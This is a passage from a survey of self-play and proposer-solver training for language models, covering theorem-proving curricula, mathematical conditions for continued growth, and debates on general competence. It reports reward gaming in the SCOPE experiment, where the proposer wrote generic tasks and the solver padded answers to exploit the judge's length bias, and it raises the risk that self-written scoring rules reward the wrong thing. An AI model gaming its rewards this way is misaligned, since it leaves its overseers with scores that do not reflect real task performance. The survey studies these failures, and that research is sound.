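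The Guide kept the proposed theorems close to the originals in length and form, but it had a smaller effect on the final result. The team fitted a curve to each run and estimated that the solver would eventually prove 67.1 percent of the original theorems with the Guide and 65.5 percent without it. Such estimates varied by about 1.1 points depending on which data the team included, so the 1.6-point gap is only modest evidence that the Guide helped the solver.

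Tying each new theorem to an unsolved one mattered more. When the team removed both that link and the Guide, the loop did no better than ordinary reinforcement learning on the original theorems. A proposer that never trained did better, but its supply of useful problems shrank as the solver mastered them.

The solver can also cause the loop to stall. With one common training method, the solver's attempts at each problem became almost identical, so nearly every pass rate was 0 or 1 and the proposer received no reward. The solver's estimated performance ceiling was then the same as without a proposer. Training only on problems with a pass rate of at most one half kept the attempts varied enough for the proposer to learn.

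STP already had a filter against artificially hard theorems, which dropped the fifth of candidates whose proofs were shortest relative to their statements. Self-guided self-play overtook STP after about a million generated outputs. With it, a model with 7 billion parameters proved more of the theorems than a related model with 671 billion parameters proved in four attempts each. The small model had up to 1,600 attempts at each theorem and trained on its successes, so this comparison does not show that it is the better prover in general. The small model also proved almost 10 percent of the 1,346 theorems that ordinary reinforcement learning had never solved, which shows that a long self-play loop can reach problems the model could not solve at the start.

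People still contributed to the curriculum. The team read problems from a long trial run, noted their flaws, and wrote instructions telling the Guide to give lower scores to problems with those flaws. The Guide never learned, and Bailey and colleagues expect that it would have to learn for the hardest theorems, because what makes a problem a good stepping stone changes as the solver improves.

*CompassPlay* (2026) proposes a more direct test of usefulness and applies it to the same 3,323 theorems. The test calculates how training on a proposed problem would change the solver's weights, and compares this with the change from training on a verified proof of a related theorem. The proposer gets a higher reward when the two changes point in similar directions. A long chain of "or" statements might have an ideal pass rate, but the proposer would get little reward for it if training on it changed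 the weights in a different direction.

### Problems from outside documents

If both roles start from the same model, the proposer has no facts that the solver lacks. *SPICE* calls this information symmetry and breaks it by giving only the proposer access to documents. The documents also help keep false statements out of the problems. SPICE did better than self-play without documents on mathematics and general reasoning.

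In SCOPE, the proposer reads a Wikipedia article and sets a task, such as a long question or a plan. The frozen judge writes a list of grading criteria from the same article. The solver sees only the task and has to search for the information it needs. The proposer's reward has the same shape as R-Zero's, but uses the solver's average grade instead of the pass rate.

Training lasted three rounds of 20 steps for each role. The table shows average scores on eight benchmarks that included research questions, planning and creative writing.

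| Starting model | Before | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Trained on about 9,000 curated tasks instead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 24.4 | 30.9 | 33.0 | 34.8 | 33.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 37.7 | 39.7 | 41.9 | 43.1 | 41.5 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 30.7 | 35.8 | 37.9 | 38.5 | 39.0 |

A model other than the training judge graded the benchmarks, so the gains are unlikely to come only from learning that judge's preferences. However, all three models improved less in the third round than in the second. When the proposer was not trained, improvement stopped after the first round.

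Because the tasks had no definite right answer, the proposer and solver also learned to earn rewards without doing their jobs well. The proposer wrote generic tasks that had little to do with the article, until the team required the judge to reject them. The solver wrote longer and longer answers because the judge tended to give longer answers higher grades, so the team reduced the reward for answers above a set length.

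### Larger models and whole environments

Most of these experiments used models with 8 billion parameters or fewer. In August 2026, SPADE extended the method to 30 billion parameters and to tasks that take many steps. Its proposer writes a Python program that defines the starting situation, the effect of each action and the scoring rules. The program might, for example, implement a word-guessing game that gives feedback after every guess. The same interface can simulate tools such as those an office assistant might use.

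SPADE's reward is a version of the regret-based design in the previous section. The proposer writes a hint for each environment, and the solver attempts the environment with and without it. The proposer earns the difference between the two scores. If the solver averages 0.8 with the hint and 0.3 without it, the reward is 0.5. As in PAIRED, the proposer earns nothing for environments that are impossible or that the solver has already mastered. This score alone would also favour a game of guessing a random password if the hint revealed it, even though the solver could not improve with practice. The method therefore depends on sensible hints as well as suitable difficulty.

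After training on games that exercised various reasoning skills, the 30-billion-parameter model averaged 5.3 points higher across eight benchmarks in mathematics, science, programming and reasoning than the best alternative trained on a fixed set of environments. This lead grew with model size. In a separate tool-use experiment, SPADE raised scores by 5.7 points on one benchmark and 13.9 on another. Over a run of at least 384 steps, the environments became more complex, with more actions that depended on earlier ones.

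These are good signs that the method isn't limited to small models or single questions. But the team found that SPADE also depended critically on documents from outside the loop and a memory of earlier environments. The model in training also wrote SPADE's scoring rules, so they may reward the wrong thing even though a computer runs them exactly as written. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, warn that a solver, a proposer and a scoring system can all adapt to one another while performance stops improving by any independent standard. Rising rewards inside the loop would not reveal this, so researchers need tests that the model did not help write.

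## Mathematical conditions for continued growth

Proposer–solver training has tended to stall in experiments, but experiments alone can't show whether a stall was inevitable or came from a particular design. Two 2026 papers therefore analyse an idealised loop in which checking is perfect and new problems never run out. One gives conditions under which the loop must keep learning, and the other describes how it can still get stuck.

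### A graph of theorems

Chen and Li call the proposer a conjecturer and the solver a prover. They treat theorems as points in an infinite graph that links theorems of similar difficulty. A prover "knows" a theorem if its success rate on that theorem is at least p. Two theorems can be linked only if, for every prover under consideration, the success rates on the two differ by at most p/2. With p = 0.8, a prover that knows a theorem succeeds at least 40 percent of the time on each of its neighbours, so it will usually find a proof within a few attempts.

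Each round has four steps.

1. Train the prover on a random sample from the current mix of theorems, all of which have known proofs.
2. Pick a theorem from the mix and move to one of its neighbours at random. This random walk is the conjecturer.
3. Discard the neighbour if the prover's success rate on it is below p/2. Otherwise, run the prover until the verifier accepts a proof.
4. Use the theorems that remain as the mix for the next round.

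The analysis rests on five assumptions:

- **Start:** some theorems, such as school-level exercises, already have known proofs.
- **Training:** with enough samples, the prover learns all but a small share ε of the current mix. This share is the training error.
- **Continuity:** links join only theorems of similar difficulty, in the sense above.
- **Access:** the conjecturer can list the neighbours of any theorem.
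- **Connection:** the graph is infinite, and every finite set of theorems has enough links leading out of it.

The training assumption covers only theorems in the current mix. It allows the prover to forget a theorem once that theorem leaves the mix, as long as the prover's success rates on neighbouring theorems stay similar.

### Measuring how well connected the graph is

Conductance, written Φ, makes the last assumption precise. For each finite set of theorems, one can divide the number of links leading out of the set by the total number of links at each of its theorems, counting links inside the set twice. For a walk that chooses among neighbours with equal probability, Φ is the largest number that none of these ratios falls below.

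On an infinite line, a stretch of n theorems has two links leading out and a total degree of 2n. The ratio is 1/n, which approaches zero as n grows, so Φ is zero. An infinite square grid also has zero conductance, because the fraction of a square's points that lie on its edge approaches zero as the square grows.

In a tree where every theorem has three neighbours, a connected set of n theorems has n + 2 links leading out and a total degree of 3n. The ratio approaches 1/3 as n grows, so Φ = 1/3. Replacing each link with a path of L links lowers Φ to 1/(4L − 1). For L = 10, a set of n branching points and all the paths that touch them has n + 2 links leading out and a total degree of 39n + 18, so the ratio approaches 1/39.

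Chen and Li illustrate links between theorems using a finite group. Each theorem states that some power of a fixed element g equals a given target, and the proof is the exponent. Multiplying the target by g raises the exponent by one, so a prover can handle the new theorem by dividing its target by g, solving the old theorem and adding one to the exponent. However, these theorems form a finite cycle, and a long stretch of it has only two links leading out. The example shows why linked theorems might be similarly hard, but it does not meet the conditions for endless growth.

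### Why knowledge grows exponentially

The main theorem states that if ε is below Φ²/2, the number of theorems the prover knows after t rounds is at least

c × [(1 − ε)/(1 − Φ²/2)]^(2t),

where c is a positive constant that depends on the starting mix, the graph and ε. The fraction is greater than one, so the bound grows exponentially.

The proof tracks how concentrated the mix is. If every theorem has the same number of neighbours, the concentration C is the sum of the squared probabilities of the theorems in the mix. An equal mix of N theorems has C = 1/N, so a low concentration means a broad mix. Three facts give the result:

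- **The walk spreads the mix out.** Every finite set has many links leading out, so probability cannot stay in one place. Each step multiplies C by at most (1 − Φ²/2)².
- **The filter undoes some of this.** At least a share 1 − ε of the mix is known, and neighbours of known theorems always pass. Discarding the rest raises the remaining probabilities by a factor of at most 1/(1 − ε), and therefore C by at most the square of that.
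- **A broad mix requires broad knowledge.** By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a set that holds a share 1 − ε of the mix has at least (1 − ε)²/C members. If a prover knows 90 percent of a mix with a concentration of 1/1,000, it knows at least 810 theorems.

Knowledge grows as long as the walk spreads to new theorems faster than training errors remove known ones. In the plain tree, Φ²/2 is 1/18, or about 5.6 percent. With a training error of 1 percent and a single starting theorem, the guaranteed number of known theorems grows by almost 10 percent a round and passes 12,000 after 100 rounds. With paths of length 10, the guaranteed number doubles only about every 1,500 rounds, even with an error of 0.01 percent.

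These guarantees hold with high probability for a chosen number of rounds. If each round of training has a chance δ of missing its target, the chance that all of them succeed is at least 1 − (t + 1)δ, a bound that falls to zero after about 1/δ rounds. A longer run therefore needs more reliable training in every round, although the required number of samples grows only with the logarithm of 1/δ.

### How forgetting can stall the loop

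Jiang (2026), in *Can Self-Play Keep Improving Itself?*, asks whether the error has to be so small. Jiang analyzes the tree with paths of length L, allowing worst-case forgetting. A curriculum's forgetting tolerance is the highest training error at which knowledge still grows without limit, whatever the prover forgets.

A lazy random walk stays where it is half the time and otherwise moves to a random neighbour. Suppose that in every round the prover has learned all the theorems within some distance of the start, has a success rate of p/2 on the border one step further out, and fails on everything beyond. The filter then rejects proposals from beyond the border but accepts those on it, which count as training errors because the prover has not learned them. Their share of the mix rises towards a fixed limit. If that limit is at most ε, the prover meets its training target in every round and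 never learns anything new.

Jiang shows that this can happen at any error above 1.5 × (1 − 2^(−1/(2L)))², which is of order 1/L². This is because a random walk covers distance slowly. On a line, it takes 100 moves on average to get 10 steps from its start, and the lazy walk takes twice as long. The prover can lose a little ground at the border each time, while the walk moves back and forth along the path.

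### What one step of memory changes

Jiang's alternative stores the previous theorem along with the current one, and never proposes returning directly to the previous one. This leaves only one neighbour to move to along a path, so the walk crosses a path of length L in exactly L rounds. At the end, it can take either of two new paths.

During one crossing, training errors leave at least a fraction (1 − ε)^L of the knowledge intact, and branching then doubles what remains. Knowledge therefore grows if 2(1 − ε)^L is greater than one, so the error tolerance is exactly 1 − 2^(−1/L). For L = 10, an error of 6 percent gives 2 × 0.94^10 = 1.08, so knowledge grows. An error of 7 percent gives 2 × 0.93^10 = 0.97, so some pattern of forgetting can stop the growth.

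The table gives the values for three path lengths.

| Path length L | Simple random walk: growth guaranteed below | Lazy random walk: can stall above | One step of memory: exact tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.6% | 12.9% | 50% |
| 10 | 0.033% | 0.17% | 6.7% |
| 100 | 0.00031% | 0.0018% | 0.69% |

For L = 10, the first figure is (1/39)²/2 = 1/3,042. The first two percentage columns describe slightly different walks, and the guarantee for the lazy walk is half the first figure, or about 0.016 percent. The lazy walk's behavior between 0.016 and 0.17 percent is not settled. Even so, one step of memory raises the tolerance to at least 38 times that of the lazy walk.

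Jiang also proves a limit for a much wider class of memoryless rules. These rules may use, in any way, the graph within k steps of the current theorem and the prover's success rates there. They still cannot identify which direction leads outwards if the prover has the same success rate on every theorem within that distance. Jiang exploits this with a prover that alternates between two states. For several rounds it can prove the theorems in a larger region, whose boundary is more than k steps from any theorem in the mix, and then for one round it cannot prove those in the outer part.

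The bound, 6 × 10^31 × k^5/L², is again of order 1/L² for fixed k. But even with k = 1, it falls below 100 percent only when L is more than about 8 × 10^15, so it shows how tolerance scales but is not useful for graphs of realistic size. Lazy rules that use only information about immediate neighbours have a better bound of 12,000/L² when L is at least 400, but this falls below the tolerance of the walk with memory only when L exceeds about 17,000. At L = 10, the proved advantage is therefore only over the lazy random walk, and a cleverer rule without memory might do better.

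The wider class includes versions of the scoring rules in STP, R-Zero and Absolute Zero, simplified to leave out stored examples, filters that compare a whole batch, and proposers that learn. Jiang's result may therefore explain why such systems stalled, but it doesn't show that this was the cause. R-Zero's decline has at least one other likely cause, since its majority answers became less accurate.

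### Keeping old problems in training

Replay, which mixes problems from earlier rounds into the training data, is meant to reduce forgetting. The same fixed border can still stall the lazy random walk at the same error, however much replay is used, because the old problems also come from inside the border.

Replay helps much more when the walk has a direction. If half the training data comes from earlier rounds, the walk with one step of memory tolerates any error below 50 percent, whatever the length of the paths. With an error of 10 percent, the prover knows at least 80 problems after 100 rounds. (This guarantee grows in a straight line, not exponentially.)

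Another option is to keep every proved problem in a library, train on all of them equally, and propose all their unproved neighbours. For L = 10, Jiang shows that knowledge then grows exponentially when the error is below about 1.8 percent, while forgetting can stall growth when the error is above 5 percent. This method therefore tolerates more error than the lazy walk but less than the walk with one step of memory. Nobody has yet shown whether a rule with limited computation per proposal can do better than order 1/L without replay.

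The advantage of one step of memory may depend on the graph being a tree. In a tree, a walk that never reverses its last step always moves away from its start, but in a graph with loops it can return there without reversing. Real mathematics surely has such loops, since people can often reach the same result by different routes. A practical system might therefore need a longer memory or a better test of novelty.

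### How much the assumptions supply

Endless growth requires an infinite supply of problems, for the same reason that exact training in a finite game must end, but an infinite supply isn't sufficient. On an infinite square grid, a prover with a training error of 1 percent can keep the lazy random walk below 2,000 known problems forever, even with replay.

*A Task-Centric Theory for Iterative Self-Improvement with Easy-to-Hard Curricula* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) analyses expert iteration (training a model on its own verified answers) when the questions come from a fixed distribution. A better model has more answers accepted, which gives it more training data for the next round. If the model's success rate is guaranteed to be at least x in one round, the theory gives a guaranteed minimum for the next. Suppose the constants in the formula make this new guarantee 1 − 0.1/√x. Starting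 from 5 percent, the guarantee rises to 55, 87 and 89 percent, then levels off just above 89. The model might do better than its guarantee, but more rounds cannot raise the guarantee past that level. The unlimited growth in Chen and Li's theorem therefore depends heavily on the supply of new, connected problems.

The training and continuity assumptions are also in tension. To justify the training assumption, Chen and Li suppose that the class of possible provers includes a perfect one, which can prove every theorem in the infinite graph. They also suppose that a single limit on the class's complexity applies to every mix of theorems, so later mixes never need more samples than earlier ones. A class this powerful might well include a prover that has memorised one theorem's proof and cannot prove the neighbouring theorem, and one such prover is enough to rule out the link. The class must therefore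 contain a perfect prover but no prover that is much better at one theorem than at the next.

There is some indirect evidence that related problems become solvable together. Bailey and colleagues looked at the last 300 theorems their solver proved. As the solver got closer to proving one of them, the simpler theorem written as a stepping stone to it was suitable for training in a larger share of rounds. But the proposer was learning too, so part of this rise could come from better stepping stones.

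A growth guarantee is more convincing if it assumes worst-case forgetting, because growth must then also survive any milder forgetting. But a stall under that assumption is weaker evidence about practice, since a real network may not forget in the most damaging way. Jiang partly answers this objection by showing that the lazy walk also stalls when the prover can improve outside its training mix only as far as the continuity assumption requires. This stall doesn't depend on the prover suddenly relearning large regions, but it still assumes that the prover forgets at the worst possible place.

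The model's conjecturer works from one theorem at a time and does not learn. It cannot combine "X implies Y" with "Y implies Z" to propose "X implies Z". Such combinations might reach new areas much faster than a walk between neighbours, so a real proposer may be able to do more than the one in the model.

### Many theorems, few ideas

Even if every assumption holds, the growth theorem counts solved problems regardless of whether they are worth solving. For example, sums such as 1 + 2 + 1 form a tree that branches at every step, because each sum has two longer neighbours, made by adding 1 or 2 at the end. If neighbouring sums are similarly hard for every prover, the theorem guarantees that the number of solved sums grows exponentially, even though the prover has learned only addition. The long chains of "or" statements in Bailey and colleagues' experiment are a practical example of this problem.

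Chen and Li respond by measuring how much of the graph is close to the prover's known theorems. They choose a small number, τ, and count the theorems within τ links of a known one. Heuristically, these are the theorems the prover could reduce to a known theorem in τ steps of reasoning.

For example, suppose there are two clusters of ten theorems. Each theorem is linked to all the others in its cluster, and a single link joins the clusters. If a prover knows six theorems in one cluster, none of them at the joining link, only the ten theorems in that cluster are within one step. If it instead knows three in each cluster, all twenty are within one step.

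Counting these theorems directly is impractical in a large graph, so Chen and Li use a substitute that depends only on the training mix D. They let the random walk continue from D for τ steps and measure how spread out the result is:

Div(D) = 1 / Σ D_τ(x)²/π(x).

Here D_τ(x) is the probability of being at theorem x after those steps, and π(x) is a weight that, for the simple random walk, is proportional to the number of neighbours x has. A high value guarantees that many theorems lie within τ steps of what a prover knows after training successfully on D.

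The improved conjecturer chooses among neighbours to maximise this value, so it favours neighbours from which further random walks would lead to different places. Suppose there are four clusters of 100 theorems, and each theorem is linked to the other 99 in its cluster and to one in each of the other three. A simple random walk leaves its cluster in about 3 percent of steps (3 of 102). By Chen and Li's formula, the improved conjecturer with τ = 1 leaves in about 74 percent. They prove that, for graphs of this kind with large clusters, it spreads across the clusters much faster than the simple random walk.

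To apply this to real theorems, Chen and Li propose training a network to produce embeddings from which the overlap between random walks can be calculated. OpenSIR also uses embeddings to reward variety, but it compares problems by meaning, whereas this method would compare them by where short walks lead. They prove that the calculation works under certain conditions but do not test it in a working theorem prover.

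The measure also does not show which theorems are worth proving. Its links represent similar difficulty rather than shared ideas. In the well-connected graphs that the growth theorem requires, every finite set of theorems already has many others within a few steps, so the tree of sums would score well. Bailey and colleagues avoided rewarding themselves for trivial variations by counting only proofs of theorems on a fixed list, but that count cannot exceed the length of the list.

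## Whether skill gained in self-play becomes general competence

Counting solved problems does not show whether the solver has become better at anything else. Researchers who expect self-play and similar methods to produce general competence mostly argue from what a superhuman system would need to do. The direct tests so far have used fairly small language models and very simple games.

### The argument that open-endedness is necessary

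Hughes and colleagues argue that any superhuman general intelligence must be open-ended, by which they mean that what it produces remains both novel and learnable to an observer.

1. A superhuman intelligence would, by definition, perform a wide range of tasks at a level no person can match.
2. People and societies gain new knowledge through open-ended invention, so a system that surpasses them must be capable of it too.
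3. A fixed collection of data is unlikely to teach this ability efficiently, because what counts as novel depends on what the system has already produced.
4. Therefore, the fastest route to such a system is one in which it keeps generating new training data as it learns.

The argument depends on the third premise, because the first two describe the finished system and leave open whether it could have learned to make discoveries by reading about them. Hughes and colleagues accept that a sufficient dataset could exist in principle, but doubt that anyone could collect it in advance, because people seldom record how ideas and inventions developed. Their doubt is plausible, but it is a judgement about efficiency, which they do not measure.

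Even if the argument is sound, it does not favour self-play in games. AlphaGo counts as open-ended for human experts, yet Hughes and colleagues say that this kind of self-play cannot by itself produce science that combines insights from different fields. AdA, the agent that learned new XLand tasks within a few attempts, had much more varied training. But Hughes and colleagues report that the novelty of its abilities began to level off after about a month, because of the limited range of tasks and the size of its network.

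Language models have the opposite problem. They are general, but if a model is trained on a fixed dataset, its output eventually stops being new to an observer who has learned what the dataset is like. Hughes and colleagues therefore propose combining language models with an open-ended process that generates new data. The language model would contribute breadth and information about what people find interesting.

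### The argument from experience

Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, argue that agents trained mainly on their own experience will exceed human ability in many fields. They reason that imitating people cannot yield knowledge that nobody has yet, such as a new theorem, and that any fixed procedure for generating data stops helping once the agent outgrows it. But an agent that acts in the world and learns from the results keeps getting new data as it improves, and measurements such as exam results or the strength of a material can serve as its reward.

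Their main example is AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that started with about 100,000 formal proofs based on human work and generated 100 million more by interacting with a proof checker. It later reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

The argument depends mainly on the premise about measurements. A proof checker can determine whether a proof is correct, but few goals outside mathematics and games have such a test. Silver and Sutton suggest rewarding a fitness assistant according to the user's heart rate, sleep and step count, but an assistant could improve all three numbers without making the user healthier. To address this, they propose letting users report how satisfied they are and adjusting the reward accordingly. This reintroduces human judgement, although people would judge results instead of plans, for example by tasting a cake instead of reading the recipe.

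Silver and Sutton write that game-playing agents "did not leap the gap" from closed problems with precise rewards to open-ended ones in the real world. They also cite an argument that pursuing even one simple reward could produce broad intelligence, since a simple goal in a complex environment may require many skills. On that view, much of the breadth has to come from the environment. A strong opponent makes Go much harder, but the environment still contains only the game.

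Several researchers have since founded companies on these ideas. According to Fortune (2026), Silver argued that reinforcement learning was the only way to surpass human knowledge. His company, Ineffable Intelligence, raised $1.1 billion at a valuation of $5 billion (Kahn, 2026, *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders," hiring veterans from Google DeepMind*). Its new cofounders include Wojciech Czarnecki, lead author of the spinning-top paper, and two others who worked on AlphaStar.

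Tim Rocktäschel, one of Hughes's co-authors, cofounded Recursive Superintelligence. In its announcement, quoted in The Decoder's *AI startup Recursive emerges from stealth with $650 million*, the company predicts that the fastest path to superintelligence will use "open-ended algorithms that drive endless innovation". It had not released a product as of May 2026, according to The Next Web's *A four-month-old startup just raised $650 million to build AI* (2026).

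Investors take the idea seriously, but their funding is not evidence that the training works. The founders also disagree about the method. Sutton now runs Oak Lab with Khurram Javed, and Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* summarises their view that the world is far more complex than any simulator, and that synthetic data is "a big mistake". If they are right, generated games and worlds will be a poor substitute for the real world, however many there are.

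### What winning leaves out

Self-play rewards only skills that affect the game's result, so skills that never matter in the game get no reward. KataGo's weakness shows that self-play can miss important skills even within one game, if they rarely matter when the program plays itself.

A similar worry applies to reinforcement learning in general. In *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) asked three researchers what technical obstacle might prevent superintelligence by 2036. Beren Millidge, chief technology officer of AI company Zyphra, suggested that AI might become extremely good at everything people turn into a benchmark or training environment but fail to carry that skill into the real world. Millidge thought this unlikely, because reinforcement learning already generalises to some extent in practice. John Schulman, a cofounder of OpenAI, agreed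 with the scenario and added that weak judgement in a few areas can hold back a model that is strong in others.

There is also a logical problem with defining an agent by its results against other agents. Suppose two players take turns claiming whole numbers from 1 to 9, and the first to hold three numbers that add up to 15 wins. The numbers can be arranged in a square:

| | | |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7 | 6 |
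| 9 | 5 | 1 |
| 4 | 3 | 8 |

In one number game, two players take turns claiming numbers from 1 to 9, and the first to hold three that add up to 15 wins. If the numbers are arranged in a 3×3 magic square, the winning sets are exactly its rows, columns and diagonals, so the game is equivalent to tic-tac-toe. A player who adds numbers and a player who looks for lines can make the same moves and get the same results against every opponent, so they would occupy the same point in a gamescape even though only the first has practised arithmetic.

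A table of game results cannot establish that an agent has learned anything useful outside the game. It doesn't rule this out either, because a network may learn a general skill as a means of winning. XLand's agents did well on new tasks built from familiar parts, which shows that some skills carry over at least that far. Experiments are needed to find out how much further they carry over.

Open-ended systems that don't depend on winning can fail in a different way, by continuing to produce novelties that nobody wants. Hughes and colleagues warn that a system exploring all of mathematics or all proteins could "rabbit-hole" into obscure theorems or useless proteins. They propose judging novelty from a human point of view. A language model could stand in for the human observer during training, since it has learned what people tend to find interesting.

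This remedy makes the curriculum depend on human data again. Silver and Sutton think that a system judged by people in advance cannot discover strategies that those people don't appreciate. The remedy is compatible with their view if people choose the goals and results in the world determine which methods work. That division is harder to maintain in pure mathematics, where a proof checker can verify a theorem but can't measure whether it was worth proving.

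### Teaching reasoning with three small games

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) test transfer most directly in *SPIRAL*. They trained language models on text versions of tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker and a simple negotiation game. Each model played both sides, writing out its reasoning before each move. It received 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. It never trained on the mathematics or science questions used to test it.

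Moving first is an advantage in tic-tac-toe, so a win means less for the first player than for the second. The team therefore kept a running average of the results for each role in each game, and rewarded the model for doing better than that average. If a win scores 1 and the first player averages 0.3 and the second −0.3, a win counts as 0.7 for the first player and 1.3 for the second. Without this correction, the model gradually stopped writing out its reasoning, and it ended with an average of about 40 percent on general reasoning tests, compared with 47 percent with the correction.

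Training lasted 400 steps. The team then tested the models on eight benchmarks, six in mathematics and two on science and general knowledge. For comparison, it trained copies to imitate 25,000 games played by a larger model.

| Starting model | Before | After imitating expert games | After self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0 | 39.7 | 44.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5 | 46.1 | 49.6 |
| Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.8 | 27.0 | 33.8 |
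| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9 | 25.0 | 25.9 |
| DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4 | 58.3 | 61.8 |

Self-play raised the average score of every model and beat imitation in each case. But base models, which are trained to predict text and have little training in answering questions, made all the large gains. Two models that had already been trained to follow instructions or to reason gained 2.0 and 1.4 points.

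Kuhn poker alone raised the smallest model's average to 43.4, a rise that was most of the gain from all three games. The game has a deck of three cards, and each player can face only six distinguishable situations, so it cannot have taught the model much mathematics. More likely, playing encouraged the model to use knowledge and habits of reasoning it already had. Because the game is so small, this result is also no evidence for the value of a long curriculum.

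### What the controls in SPIRAL establish

Liu and colleagues attribute the gains to opponents that improve along with the model. They compared self-play with training against three fixed opponents: one that moved at random and two existing language models. Training against the random player collapsed. Training against the language models improved performance at first, but it then levelled off below self-play. This is reasonable evidence that the choice of opponent mattered.

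Liu and colleagues also compared win rates during training. The model's win rate against a fixed Gemini model rose from 0 to 62.5 percent, which they read as exploitation of that opponent. In self-play, its win rate against a version from 16 steps earlier stayed at 51 or 52 percent, which they read as a steady challenge. The self-play figure is weak support for that reading, because a model that had stopped learning would also win about half its games against its recent self.

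To find out what had transferred, the team had GPT-4.1 look for three habits of reasoning in 290 games and 46,792 mathematics solutions. Late in training, the model worked through cases one at a time in 72 percent of games and 71 percent of solutions. It calculated expected values in 78 percent of games but only 28 percent of solutions. The same habits appear in both settings, but the model may not have learned them from the games, since working through cases is an ordinary way to solve a mathematics problem.

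Tests on games outside the training set give a clearer picture. The table shows win rates against another Gemini model.

| Model | Snake | Pig Dice | Truth and Deception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 7.8% | 0.2% | 49.6% |
| Trained on tic-tac-toe only | 28.1% | 97.6% | 79.9% |
| Trained on Kuhn poker only | 27.7% | 98.8% | 81.6% |
| Trained on negotiation only | 26.4% | 98.6% | 82.8% |
| Trained on all three games | 31.6% | 99.8% | 84.0% |
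| Instruction-tuned model | 25.2% | 97.6% | 75.5% |

Training on all three games worked best, but any one of them produced most of the improvement, and so did ordinary instruction tuning. The base model had also done worse than random moves at tic-tac-toe and Kuhn poker. Much of the early gain may therefore have come from learning to read the rules and give a valid move. (Octothinker began at 22.1 percent on a science test with four options per question, where guessing would average 25 percent, so it may have had the same trouble with answering.)

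Learning to give valid answers cannot easily explain all of the improvement, because models that imitated expert games would have learned this too, and self-play still did better. *Stratagem* (2026) develops the approach further by targeting two obstacles to transfer: rules of thumb that work in only one game, and the habit of treating each turn as a fresh problem. It reports better results in mathematics from this training. *GameSmith* (2026) extends zero-sum self-play to synthesised games.

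### Improvement from meaningless rewards

Some language models get better at mathematics benchmarks even when their rewards carry no information. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), rewarding Qwen2.5-Math-7B at random raised its score on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, by 21.4 points. Rewarding correct answers raised it by 29.1 points. Random rewards barely helped Llama and OLMo models or made them worse, and the Qwen model's gains largely disappeared on a newer test.

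Researchers disagree about the reason.

- **Memorised answers.** Given the first 60 percent of each MATH-500 problem, the Qwen model could reproduce the rest for more than half of them, compared with about 4 percent for a Llama model. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that meaningless rewards push the model towards recalling stored answers.
- **A side effect of the training method.** Clipping, the limit that PPO and similar methods place on each update, could strengthen whatever the model already tends to do, which for this model includes solving problems in the style of computer code. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that under random rewards, clipping mainly changes how varied the model's answers are.
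- **A strong starting model.** Other researchers think the effect of clipping is too small to carry a signal, and report gains in some models outside the Qwen family.

*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) tested the same Qwen model on newly generated arithmetic problems, which it could not have memorised. Correct rewards produced steady improvement. Random rewards produced small, unstable gains at best, and rewarding wrong answers caused performance to collapse. This is good evidence that correct rewards matter when the problems are new.

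In an October 2026 experiment, *Probe with Participation Trophies*, researchers gave random rewards to OLMo models and sometimes replaced the problems with meaningless strings of text. The results depended strongly on whether an instruction to solve a mathematics problem accompanied these strings. The proposed explanation is that random rewards can help if the starting model can already produce useful behaviour and something in the prompt brings it out.

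This matters for SPIRAL because a game could bring out existing abilities in the same way. Liu and colleagues cite the collapse against a random opponent as evidence against this explanation. But good play still beats a random opponent more often, so the rewards in that test still depended partly on how well the model played. A closer control would keep the self-play games but decide each winner by coin toss. If benchmark scores still rose, the outcomes of the games could not be the cause.

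Octothinker's large gain suggests that SPIRAL's results aren't limited to Qwen models. But the experiments don't distinguish new reasoning ability from better use of existing ability. Better use of existing ability would still be valuable in practice, though it couldn't support an endless curriculum by itself, because the gains would end once training had brought out what the model could already do.

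### Where today's general systems come from

The most general AI systems of late 2026 are language models trained first on enormous amounts of human text and then with reinforcement learning. On Patel's podcast, Charlie O'Neill of the AI company Baseten called the combination of a transformer and reinforcement learning "basically the current recipe". Yang and colleagues write that recent systems also use more computation when producing an answer.

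Reinforcement learning does not always involve self-play. In mathematics, models are usually trained on problems with known answers, and training reinforces their successful attempts. The curriculum consists of the tasks developers have assembled, since no opponent adapts to the model's progress and nothing generates harder problems as it improves.

People still design many of those tasks. In *Making sense of Recursive Self Improvement*, the pseudonymous commentator invertedpassion (2026) describes an industry that hires experts to build simulated workplaces and sells thousands of these simulations to AI companies. A specialist in cross-border acquisitions, for instance, might prepare documents, spreadsheets and success criteria. AI agents increasingly help with this work, which could greatly increase the supply of tasks.

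The leading companies do not appear to have published how much self-play they use to train their general models. Published work on smaller models, such as R-Zero and SPADE, shows that the methods exist, and larger companies could be using them privately, though this is conjecture. Yang and colleagues describe five levels of independence from human supervision, beginning with people judging each answer. In the last level, which they present as an ideal, the model, its tasks, its rewards and its environments all develop together.

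The success of these systems therefore strongly supports reinforcement learning on top of human text, but provides little evidence for or against self-play.

### Generality as reusable parts

If harder opponents and tasks don't guarantee general competence, the goal may need a different definition. Momennejad and Raileanu (2026), in *A Compositional Framework for Open-ended Intelligence*, define open-endedness by how much a system can build from a small set of reusable parts.

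They call these parts primitives. Some represent parts of the world, such as objects and states, and others are basic operations, such as retrieving a similar case, measuring a distance or checking a result. A set of rules determines how to combine them, for example by doing one after another, repeating them or choosing between them. If P is the set of primitives and C the set of rules, the closure L(P, C) contains everything one can build from the primitives using the rules.

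For example, a system that can compare and swap two neighbouring items, and repeat these operations as often as necessary, can sort a list of any length without learning a new skill. A system that had memorised how to sort every list of five items would have many more skills but would fail on a list of six.

Progress under this definition means building a wider range of solutions from a smaller set of parts. Momennejad and Raileanu argue that POET and XLand mostly reuse whole skills when a similar situation comes up, and seldom break them into parts that would work in other situations. Consistent with this criticism, the XLand agent could build one ramp but failed when a task required several.

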